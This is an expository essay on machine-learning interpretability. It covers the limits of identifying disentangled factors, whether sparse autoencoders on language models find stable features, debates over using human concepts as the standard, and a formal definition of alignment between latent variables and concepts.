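Luck would matter less if researchers could identify the good networks, but disentanglement scores require labels, which unsupervised methods are meant to do without. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, such as how accurately a network reconstructs its input, and found no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing a setting by its score on one dataset and reusing it. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected network 80.7 percent of the time. This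 fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent, hardly better than guessing, when the measure also changed.

The penalties also did not always make the latent variables independent. For each picture, the encoder gives every latent variable an average and a spread, and training draws a random value from that range. Stronger penalties generally made these random values less correlated. But researchers usually use the averages as the representation, and for most methods stronger penalties made the averages more correlated.

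The networks behind these results all shared one architecture, the images were simple, and the settings were fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with other settings. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* later extended the study to more than 14,000 networks and eight image collections and reached the same conclusion about seeds and labels. Researchers are still expected to state which assumptions or supervision they rely on.

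### Buying identifiability back

Khemakhem and colleagues proposed one such assumption, in which each observation comes with extra information, such as a class label or the time of recording, and the factors are independent once that information is known. The distribution of each factor must also change with that information.

The Gaussian example shows why this helps. Suppose x and y both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but the variance of x rises to 4 in the afternoon. In the morning, u and v are independent, just as x and y are. In the afternoon, the round cloud becomes an ellipse, and the covariance of u and v is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only x and y are independent at both times of day. If only the averages of x and y had changed, the cloud would have moved but stayed round, and the rotation would still be undetectable. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that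 a change in the averages alone can leave such a rotation undetectable.

Their theorem also covers nonlinear decoders, provided that different factors always give different data (apart from noise). Under some further technical conditions, it determines the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, change of scale for each. In simulations with five factors and 40 time segments, the recovered variables had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true factors, while three autoencoders that ignored the segment labels failed to recover them.

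The labels have to be numerous and varied. With n factors and k adjustable parameters per factor, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 distinct labels, so five factors whose average and variance both change would need eleven. Knowing which of two toy sets an object came from gives only two labels, which is too few even for two continuous factors with one parameter each, since those need three. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result also held for discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The labels don't have to name the factors; time stamps, for example, are enough.

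Another approach uses pairs of observations from before and after a change, and assumes that few things change at once. Suppose someone repaints or resizes one of the objects whose size (A) and colour (B) were set by coin tosses. Repainting changes B and A xor B, while resizing changes A and A xor B. If the latent variables are A and B, each edit changes only one of them, but with either of the other pairs, one of the edits changes both variables. A rule that prefers the fewest changes therefore picks size and colour.

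But it does so because of the edits. As with the symmetry definition, other basic changes ("repaint" and "resize and repaint together") would favour A and A xor B. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for language. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and it provably recovers whatever varies between them, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it will not recover either separately. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

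Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use data collected under varied conditions and do not try to recover all the factors. They define a concept as a linear function of the underlying factors, so the points where a concept has a fixed value form a flat slice, or affine subspace, of the space of factors. Each of their data sets contains observations in which some concept takes roughly a given value, and a sufficiently diverse group of these data sets determines the concepts. A concept can combine several factors, as in "bigger and further to the right". If size and position were the factors, this concept would be entangled under the definitions in the previous section.

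### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

In a language model there is no drawing program to consult. The model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers in which a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

where F is large but only a few of the weights zᵢ are above zero for any one piece of text. Each direction, together with its weight, is a feature. The hope is that sparsity singles out the features the model really uses.

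Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the same order. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). Only 42 percent were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 percent. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

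A feature found in only one of two runs can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A clear label is therefore not evidence that a feature is the only possible one, and automatic methods can find plausible labels even in networks with random weights.

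The overlap depends a good deal on the setup. Paulo and Belrose found that it increased with longer training and was lower in larger autoencoders. An older design, which penalises the total size of the weights, was more stable than the newer one, which keeps a fixed number of features active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. Those that did not reappear were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less.

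The individual directions of these unstable features differed between runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. This looks like the Gaussian example, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

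Some of the disagreement may have causes other than a lack of identifiability. Training can get stuck on solutions that are good but not the best, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results. The amount of data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's behaviour nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Autoencoders with different features can evidently perform about equally well, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

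Changing the number of features raises a similar problem. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and others (2025) showed that an autoencoder's features vary with its size, and therefore denied that the features are canonical units. For instance, a broad feature in a small autoencoder may split into several narrower features in a larger one.

### When sparsity is enough

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check whether an assumption such as sparsity determines the features completely. It considers ways of re-expressing the concepts, for instance by rotating them. After such a change, the distribution of the concepts may still fit the researcher's assumptions about it, and the decoder may be able to absorb the change without breaking the assumptions about the decoder. Squires and Ravikumar prove, for a broad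 class of models, that the concepts are identifiable if only harmless re-expressions meet both conditions.

In the simple case of linear ICA, a linear decoder can offset any invertible linear change to the factors, so the data stay the same. Requiring the factors to be independent and have equal variances rules out all of these changes except rotations and reflections. Also requiring that at most one factor be Gaussian leaves only harmless changes, such as reordering the factors.

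The data determine sparse features up to order and scale if at most s features are active at once, every combination of s features can occur, and any 2s of the feature directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The last condition concerns 2s directions because two different codes with s active features each can involve that many between them. If those directions were linearly dependent, both codes could give the same activations, and nobody could tell which was correct. With 64 active features, as in the GPT-2 experiments, every set of 128 directions would have to be linearly independent. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't impose this condition, so their features aren't guaranteed to be identifiable, although a researcher can check for this after training.

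Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model's activations are sums of at most K features from a fixed set, and that texts combine these "atomic" features in sufficiently rich ways. They prove that any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would be concise, but to describe a tree standing alone she would need that word plus another to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the two sometimes appear apart, but if they always appeared together, no method could separate them.

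The theory also predicts that a small autoencoder will find the most common atomic features, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match at every larger size tested, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of data shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15 percent. Some broad features that had split at medium sizes reappeared in the largest autoencoders.

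This is the best evidence so far that sparsity yields stable features, and it is reasonably consistent with the experiments on seeds. If common features are stable and rare ones are not, a small autoencoder's features can persist in larger ones even when two large autoencoders differ in many of their other features. But the theorem assumes that atomic features exist, and roughly 30 percent of the small autoencoders' features did not persist at every size. A stable feature also doesn't have to match anything a person would recognise.

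Identifying the factors requires some assumption beyond the data, but that assumption need not refer to human concepts such as size or colour. Under the right conditions, it can be enough to assume that the factors are non-Gaussian, that the data have time stamps, that each change affects few things, or that only a limited number of features are active. Any factors that satisfy the chosen assumption will qualify, as the example of the repainted and resized objects showed. Someone who wants variables she can name must therefore either find an assumption that happens to favour her concepts or use those concepts as the assumption.

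## Why human concepts are used as the standard

Marconato and colleagues choose to build the person's concepts into the definition. They count a representation as interpretable only if its variables match the vocabulary of the particular person who has to read them. The argument for this standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A representation is interpretable to someone, not in itself.
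2. A person understands a latent variable when she can tell which of her concepts it tracks and predict how it will change.
3. Criteria that leave her out, such as independence, sparsity, orthogonality or brevity, do not ensure this.
4. So a definition of interpretability has to mention her concepts.

Critics dispute all three premises. The premises also don't quite establish the conclusion, because a definition could refer to the person's purposes instead of her concepts.

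### Interpretable to whom?

Researchers often treat interpretability as a property that linear models and decision trees have and deep neural networks lack. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that people who made such claims rarely said what they meant by interpretability, and he distinguished three ideas. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand how training behaves, for instance because we can prove that training always reaches the same solution.

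Algorithmic transparency does not depend on the observer, since a proof of convergence holds for everyone. But this kind of transparency does not show what the variables stand for.

Simulatability depends on the reader, because "reasonable" is subjective. Lipton adds, however, that human cognition is so limited that the disagreement can only span a few orders of magnitude. This is probably the best case for treating interpretability as a property of the model, since a researcher can report the number of nodes in a decision tree without referring to any particular reader. Measured by size, a very deep tree may be less simulatable than a compact neural network, so the usual ranking of model types fails, but size is still a property of the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, although it also calls interpretability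 ill-defined and often subjective.

Counting nodes works as a measure of a decision tree's interpretability because people differ fairly little in how many steps they can follow, though they differ much more in which concepts they know. One of Lipton's examples is a node that selects all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A tree with three such nodes is short enough for any reader to follow, but only those who know what diastolic pressure is will understand what it means.

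Another approach that ignores the reader is to ask only how the model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) characterises *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of research that tries to explain a network's internal workings, as a search for the mechanisms by which a model works. A mechanism exists whether or not anybody understands it, so it makes sense to judge an explanation's accuracy by whether it gets the mechanism right. But accuracy alone doesn't make an explanation useful. A complete printout of the network's weights also gets the mechanism right, yet nobody would learn much from reading it, so we need another standard for choosing among accurate descriptions.

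In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that we need the notion of interpretability. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They could pursue those ends directly, and some ways of doing so involve no interpretation.

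A case that Lipton retells shows the limits of this objection. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given asthmatic patients less treatment. Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could compare the model's predictions for patients with and without it, as Krishnan would presumably recommend. Someone who had never thought of asthma could find the problem in the model only by recognising that some part of it represented asthma. Krishnan's objection is therefore strong when people know what they are worried about, but weaker when they don't. It also doesn't challenge the first premise, since interpretability, even if it is only sometimes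 worth having, is still interpretability to someone.

### Calculating without understanding

The second premise requires both recognising a concept and predicting a change, and a person can do one without the other. For example, anyone who knows some algebra can compute y = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and can see that y falls by 2 when x₂ rises by 1, without knowing whether x₂ is a blood pressure or a rainfall total.

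*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability by how often people chose the correct output of a formula from several options, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaved when one of its variables moved within an interval. In principle, a respondent could answer every question correctly without attaching a meaning to any of the symbols.

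Lipton's own version of decomposability also requires the inputs to be interpretable, which rules out anonymous features. But he warns against relying on it. A linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Readers can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the weight even if they know what "vaccinated" means and the variable tracks vaccination perfectly.

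So if simulatability is enough for understanding, the second premise is false for small formulas. It is much more plausible for large networks, where nobody can do the arithmetic. An encoder may put a picture's pixels through millions of multiplications to produce a single latent variable. A person who knows that the variable tracks size can use her concept of size to predict, without doing the multiplications, that the variable will be higher for a bigger object. The premise is best read as a claim about what people can manage with large networks, not as an analysis of the word "understand".

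People also come to understand things by using them. After a few weeks with a synthesiser whose knobs are unlabelled, a musician may know exactly what one of them does to the sound, and use it well, without having a word for the effect. She seems to understand the knob even though it matched none of the concepts she started with. She has probably acquired a new concept, which means that her vocabulary is not fixed in advance, and that a test against her existing concepts would have rejected a variable she was able to learn.

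Language models have something like these knobs. Researchers can make a model refuse requests more often by adding a chosen direction to its activations, and adding more of it strengthens the effect. Joshi and colleagues call this a handle for control, but deny that it shows that the model has a variable for refusal. The direction may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. If so, someone who has learned the direction's effects by trial and error can predict them on inputs like the ones she has tried, but has little reason to trust her predictions on other inputs.

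### Four criteria that prefer the wrong variable

Many designers have tried to make variables interpretable without consulting the people who will interpret them. Marconato and colleagues describe one kind of network that penalises variables for being active too often, and another that forces them to be orthogonal and puts them on comparable scales. They say it is unclear how these properties relate to interpretability.

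The toy collection from the earlier sections shows why human concepts are used as the standard. Most of its large objects are red, and most of its small ones are not. One encoder has a variable for size (1 for large) and one for colour (1 for red). Another keeps size but replaces colour with "atypicality", which is 1 when an object has the unusual colour for its size. Both encoders keep all the information.

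| Criterion | Size and colour | Size and atypicality |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: total correlation, in bits | 0.53 | 0 |
| Orthogonality: correlation between the two variables | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sparsity: average number of variables equal to 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Brevity: bits per object, coding each variable separately | 2.0 | 1.47 |

Lower is better in every row, so atypicality scores better than colour on all four criteria. Its last two figures are low because only one object in ten is atypical, so the variable is rarely active and takes less than half a bit to record on average. A person who expects a colour variable and labels this one "red" will be right about every small object and wrong about every large one.

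In this example, however, the criteria still selected a concept the person could understand, even though it wasn't the one she had in mind. "An odd colour for its size" is an intelligible idea, and a toy collector might care about it more than about colour.

Prototype networks are a worse case. They memorise training examples, or parts of them, and classify a new picture by how well it matches. The approach is appealing because people often reason from past cases too. But the network measures similarity in its latent space rather than by a human standard, and it is trained mainly for accuracy. According to Marconato and colleagues, who cite studies by Hoffmann and others and by Xu-Darme and others, a prototype can therefore match a part of an image with no useful meaning, such as an arbitrary mixture of foreground and background.

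### Better predictions, less coherent topics

The best-known experiment on this question used topic models, which sort text documents into themes without labels. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics, so a topic's share of a document is a latent variable. Researchers had usually judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and had assumed the topics made sense to people.

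Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested the assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They trained three types of topic model on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, using 50, 100 and 150 topics, and held back a fifth of the articles to test the models' predictions. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to do two tasks, with eight workers doing each job.

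In the first task, a worker saw six words in random order and had to find the one that didn't belong. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. This is easy with "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", because every word except "apple" is an animal, but people can only guess if a topic has no theme. In the second task, workers saw the title and opening sentences of an article along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the topics the model had weighted most heavily for that article, and workers had to pick out the fourth.

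The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, was generally the best predictor. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it ranked the words in a held-back article 852nd in the vocabulary on average, compared with 930th for an older model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). The correlated topic model had the best average rank in five of the six comparisons, though the highest likelihood in only three. Yet the workers agreed least with its topics. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with lower agreement between the workers and the model.

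The workers readily found the intruder among "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". In another topic from LDA, the top words were "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. For whole articles, the workers agreed with the model on narrow subjects such as the Lindy Hop, a dance, but disagreed with it on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

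This is good evidence that a score computed from the data alone can favor models whose topics people find less coherent. It supports the third premise less directly than its reputation suggests, because predictive accuracy is not one of the premise's four criteria. LDA, which did better with the workers, also treats the topics in a document as nearly independent, whereas the correlated model drops that assumption. If anything, then, independence went along with coherence here. Chang and colleagues also mention that the comparison may be flawed, because the correlated model's intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot. The correlated model's topics still made some sense to the workers, as average success at finding the intruder was roughly 65 to 80 percent across the models, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

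Chang and colleagues had no agreed list of topics to compare the models with, so they used human judgement as the standard. This let them measure how well the models fit human concepts without writing those concepts down or compiling a complete vocabulary for each worker.

### Defining interpretability by symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to test. It defines an interpretable model by four symmetries, which are properties that must still hold after a certain kind of change. This definition at first seems like an alternative to the human standard.

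*Inference equivariance* makes simulatability precise. Suppose a user has a way to translate the model's inputs and outputs into her own terms, and a mental model of how inputs lead to outputs. She can translate the input and predict the result herself, or let the model compute the result and translate that. If both methods always give the same answer, she can predict the model. But checking every case is infeasible, since even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) versions.

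*Information invariance* makes the check more manageable. It requires that the model can compress its input into a much smaller set of variables without losing anything relevant to the output, so a user who knows those variables can ignore the pixels.

The translation must also preserve meaning, which is the purpose of *concept closure*. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions together with the objects they fit. Translating "black" into French as *noir*, rather than *un* ("a"), is sound because "black" and *noir* apply to the same objects.

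*Structural invariance* requires the model to combine its concepts in a way that the user can reason about. For example, a model might compute A xor B, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce this function, because no weighted sum of A and B with a single cut-off gives the right answer in all four cases. A researcher who can also use a function with a kink in it can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

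Concept closure reintroduces human semantics, because the model's "red" must cover the things that the user calls red. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that inference equivariance and structural invariance also refer to a human. Only information invariance does not, and it gives no reason to prefer colour to atypicality, since either variable, together with size, preserves the same information. The symmetries therefore make the human standard more detailed but do not replace it. Joshi and colleagues criticise this reliance on human concepts, because researchers who look only for structure that respects human-interpretable symmetries may overlook other structure that affects what the model does.

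*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a longer work with several of the same contributors, starts from three premises about the user. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to her, the model's output must depend only on those shared concepts, and the model must combine them in ways she has the time and capacity to follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if she understands every condition.

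Barbiero and colleagues assume agreement about meaning, so their theory can't be used to prove that interpretability requires it. Their reason for the assumption is that a user and a model need an unambiguous language to communicate. They compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which gives a different but consistent geometry. They also allow the user to be another AI system, in which case the relevant concepts would be that system's, not a person's.

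Their experiments show why agreement about meaning needs checking. They made a series of copies of an image of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and tested whether three models that handle both images and text ranked them correctly. All three made substantial errors. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, could change their answer about which of two images was redder when the images swapped places. Yet the researchers recovered the correct order perfectly from Moondream2's own internal encoding, by matching each test image to the nearest of a set of reference images ordered by redness. Changing an answer because the images swapped places is a fault whatever "red" means, but a model that consistently ranked the images in some other order would be wrong only by reference to what people mean by "red".

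Another experiment shows that a model can have too many shared concepts for them to help. Steerling-8B is a language model built around concepts, about 33,000 of which have labels from its training data. Barbiero and colleagues set the unlabelled concepts aside and found that the model's choice of the next word fragment depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled ones, which is still far too many for a person to inspect. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

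### Judging by results

The pragmatic view disputes the step from the premises to the conclusion. If sparsity and similar measures are poor guides, researchers could judge their methods by results, without comparing variables with human concepts. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has adopted this approach. It has moved away from its earlier ambition to reverse-engineer networks and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests chosen to stand in for a larger goal. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presents the change as a way to have more effect on the safety of today's models.

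Testing a method on a proxy task has an advantage over the human standard, because the method can fail in a way that its inventor can't explain away. A variable may seem to match a familiar concept but turn out to be useless. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues similarly that opacity in medicine is a problem only when it gets in the way of particular purposes. The two he names are making sure that a model works beyond its training data and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

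Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations of that success that would fail on the real goal. They cite detectors that were built on sparse autoencoder features and stopped working when the data changed. The reply is fair, but it supports only the demand for identifiability, not the demand that the identified variables match human concepts. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 post in which Nanda and others set out the view, raises a different worry, that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter imagines asking Newton or Darwin to do so.

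How much the pragmatic view differs from the human standard depends on the task. A detector for harmful requests can succeed using features that no one can name. But when a doctor relies on an explanation to decide whether to overrule a model, the explanation has to use terms as she understands them. Grote's second purpose is of this kind. For such tasks, a pragmatic test, like the word-intrusion test, will reward a match with the user's concepts even though the definition doesn't mention them.

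### Necessary for what?

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that matching concepts are enough for interpretability. A person may misread an explanation made of familiar concepts because she is distracted, confused or overloaded. The flu model and the 500 concepts in Steerling-8B suggest that even an attentive reader can make mistakes or give up.

They also do not claim that the match must be perfect. People can communicate without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a small difference between a variable and a concept should do little harm. Only the concepts used in explanations need to match. If a classifier sorts apples into ripe and unripe, and its explanations use "red" but never "blue", only "red" has to mean what the user thinks it means.

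The argument still supports a narrower claim than its original conclusion about interpretability in general. If an explanation of a model uses the names of a particular person's concepts, the variables behind those names must match her concepts closely enough for her purpose. Otherwise she will be misled without warning, like the person who labelled atypicality "red". The objections from simulatability and practical use don't refute this claim, because they describe ways of understanding or controlling a model that don't rely on names. For those, human concepts are one useful standard among several.

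Marconato and colleagues leave the tolerance for mismatch between learned representations and human concepts to be set for each application, but measuring a mismatch requires an exact definition of a match.

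## Alignment between latent variables and human concepts

Marconato and colleagues base their definition of alignment on the knob game from the first section, in which a person turns the size knob, sees which latent variable changes and names that variable "size". They call this name transfer. A representation is aligned with the person's concepts if the way its variables change lets her name them all correctly.

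In reply to a referee, Marconato and colleagues described name transfer as "purely hypothetical". They do not expect anyone to vary every latent variable by hand, and they propose alignment as a property that researchers can measure instead. In practice, researchers usually run labeled pictures through the encoder and look for variables that match the labels. If they trained the encoder on those labels, each variable has a name from the start, but the person interpreting it still needs to check that it represents what she means by that name.

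Alignment reduces the number of examples a person needs to work out what the latent variables mean. Suppose the person has 20 yes-or-no concepts, and the latent variables contain the same information in scrambled form. Marconato and colleagues point out that unscrambling it could take one labelled example for every combination of concepts, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. If each variable tracks one concept, changing each of the 20 variables once is enough to show which concept it tracks.

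### The two conditions

The definition starts with a simple case, in which the person understands some of the generative factors and turning one knob does not move the others. Let G_π(j) be the factor that belongs to latent variable Mⱼ. The representation is aligned if every variable meant for the person can take the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where Nⱼ is independent random noise, and if two conditions hold:

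- **D1.** Each variable responds to one concept only. As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, changing the other factors makes no difference to Mⱼ. Each concept must also have at least one variable.
- **D2.** Each variable responds monotonically on average. As G_π(j) increases, the average of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

For example, let an object's size s and hue h each range from 0 to 1, with hue going from yellow to red. The table gives the values of three possible pairs of latent variables for one object, then their values after someone turns a single knob from that starting point.

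| Latent variables | Start: s = 0.1, h = 0.5 | Size turned up to 0.214 | Hue turned up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2s + 1, 1 − h) | (1.20, 0.50) | (1.43, 0.50) | (1.20, 0.20) |
| (s + h, h) | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.80) |
| (sin 10s, h) | (0.84, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.80) |

The pair (2s + 1, 1 − h) is aligned. Each knob changes only one variable, and the second variable always falls as hue rises, which D2 allows.

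The pair (s + h, h) breaks D1 because changing the hue changes both variables. No information is missing, since subtracting the second variable from the first gives the size. But a person who labels the first variable "size" will mistake redder objects for larger ones. If sizes and hues are independent and evenly spread, ranking two random objects by the first variable will put their sizes in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

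The pair (sin 10s, h) satisfies D1, because its first variable depends on size alone, but it breaks D2. The first variable rises until s reaches 0.157, falls until 0.471, rises until 0.785 and then falls. Sizes 0.1, 0.214, 0.728 and 0.842 all give a reading of 0.84, so the person can turn the size knob from 0.1 to 0.214 and end up with the same reading.

A variable can break D2 without confusing different sizes in this way. For example, it could equal s + 0.5 for sizes below 0.5 and s − 0.5 for the rest, which swaps the two halves of the size scale. The smallest and largest sizes would both have the value 0.5, but every other value would belong to exactly one size. However, an object of size 0.4 would have the value 0.9, while one of size 0.6 would have the value 0.1. Marconato and colleagues mention this kind of shuffling as an extreme case in which the person could not anticipate what changing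 the variable would do.

They chose monotonicity because it covers changes that plainly preserve meaning, such as a change of units, and also gentle curves such as a logarithm. They meant it as a cautious choice and allow stricter versions for particular applications. However, D2 requires monotonicity only "on average", so it permits fairly noisy readings. Suppose the average reading rises steadily by a total of 1 from the smallest object to the largest, and each reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. D2 holds exactly, yet the largest object gives a higher reading than the smallest only 53 percent of the time.

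The definition does not require one variable per concept, so a representation can hold the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The network can also keep other latent variables that nobody needs to understand, for instance to help reconstruct the image. But the variables meant for the person must contain no information about factors she does not understand, so alignment rules out concept leakage.

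### Why disentanglement is not enough

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to the causal definition of disentanglement, under which each latent variable has some factor for which EMPIDA is zero. When that factor is held fixed, changing the other factors does not affect the latent variable.

If D1 holds and M depends only on size, then once the size is set, also setting the hue does not change the distribution of M. EMPIDA for size is therefore zero.

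For the other direction, suppose that M depends on both size and hue but EMPIDA for size is zero. Then, at any given size, each hue must produce the same distribution of M as the average over all hues. This means M does not depend on hue, which contradicts the assumption. The variable s + h illustrates this. With hues evenly spread, it averages s + 0.5 when only the size is set, but it equals s + 1 when the hue is also set to 1. So the variable still changes with hue when the size is fixed, and by symmetry it still changes with size when the hue is fixed.

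The pair (sin 10s, h) is therefore perfectly disentangled but not aligned, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement. D2 also rules out the second section's encoder that gives the same output for every picture, because its average output never rises or falls.

The proof covers only the part of D1 that prevents a variable from depending on other factors. D1 also requires every concept to have a variable, which disentanglement does not. For example, the pair (s, 2s) is disentangled because both variables depend only on size, but neither tracks hue. Alignment therefore requires slightly more than disentanglement, even without D2.

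Recovery of the true factors is the earlier definition closest to alignment, because any change of scale it allows must always increase or always decrease. A network that recovers size and hue in this sense therefore satisfies both D1 and D2 for them. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that their definition matches a known form of identifiability in this simple case, but point out that identifiability concerns the generative factors, whereas alignment concerns the person's concepts. They also do not assume that the map from her concepts to the latent variables is exact or injective (an injective map always gives different outputs for different inputs).

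### Turning a knob on a human concept

Marconato and colleagues keep the two conditions but replace the factors G with a person's concepts H, so that person supplies the list of factors. In the toy collection, a variable for "an odd colour for its size" violates D1 for someone who thinks in terms of size and colour, but it is aligned for a collector who thinks in terms of size and oddness.

The conditions in the definition are the same for everyone, and only the list of concepts varies from person to person. A referee for the paper by Marconato and colleagues called it "a rather strong claim" that this captures human subjectivity, but considered the point philosophical and recommended publication.

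A more practical difficulty is defining what it means to intervene on a human concept. In the model of the two observers, the picture causes both the person's judgement and the latent variables, so changing her judgement would not change the latent variables. Someone has to change the object until she judges it differently, and there may be several ways to do that. For example, repainting a ball or switching on a red lamp can make it look redder, but an encoder with separate variables for paint and lighting will respond with a different variable in each case.

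Marconato and colleagues obtain the map from human concepts to latent variables by averaging over everything else, including the picture and the factors that produced it. This gives a definite map, but it can bring back the problem with correlations. If most of the red objects in a collection stand under red lamps, the average value of the lighting variable will rise with the person's judgements of redness, and the variable will look aligned with "red". The definition works best when the human concepts correspond to things that can be changed separately, as in the single-object pictures.

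### Blocks of concepts

D2 only makes sense if a concept's values have an order. Shapes such as squares, ellipses and hearts have no natural order. Hues from yellow to red are ordered, but on a full colour wheel hue returns to where it started, so no continuous variable can keep increasing all the way round.

For such cases, Marconato and colleagues define block-wise alignment. They sort the concepts into blocks and the latent variables into blocks, and they transfer names from block to block instead of from concept to variable. D1 then requires each block of latent variables to respond to only one block of concepts, although the variables can mix the concepts inside that block in any way. The new D2 requires the average values of the latent variables to determine the values of the concepts, so that the map is invertible. It also requires the map to be simulatable, which here means that the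 person can work out how it behaves.

For example, a person may describe an object's position by its horizontal distance x and vertical distance y from the centre, while a network uses polar coordinates (the straight-line distance from the centre and an angle). An object at x = 3, y = 4 is at distance 5 and an angle of 53°. Moving it to x = 6 changes the distance to 7.2 and the angle to 34°, so changing x alone changes both latent variables. The distance also isn't monotonic in x. As x goes from −3 to 0 to 3, with y still at 4, the distance goes from 5 to 4 and back to 5. Neither variable can be named under the original conditions, but the pair can be called "position" under the block-wise ones. The joint angles of the robot arm from the first section form a similar block.

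Polar coordinates do not strictly satisfy the definition. For continuous variables, the definition requires a map that is smooth in both directions, but an object at the centre has no angle, and the angle jumps from 360° to 0° after a full turn.

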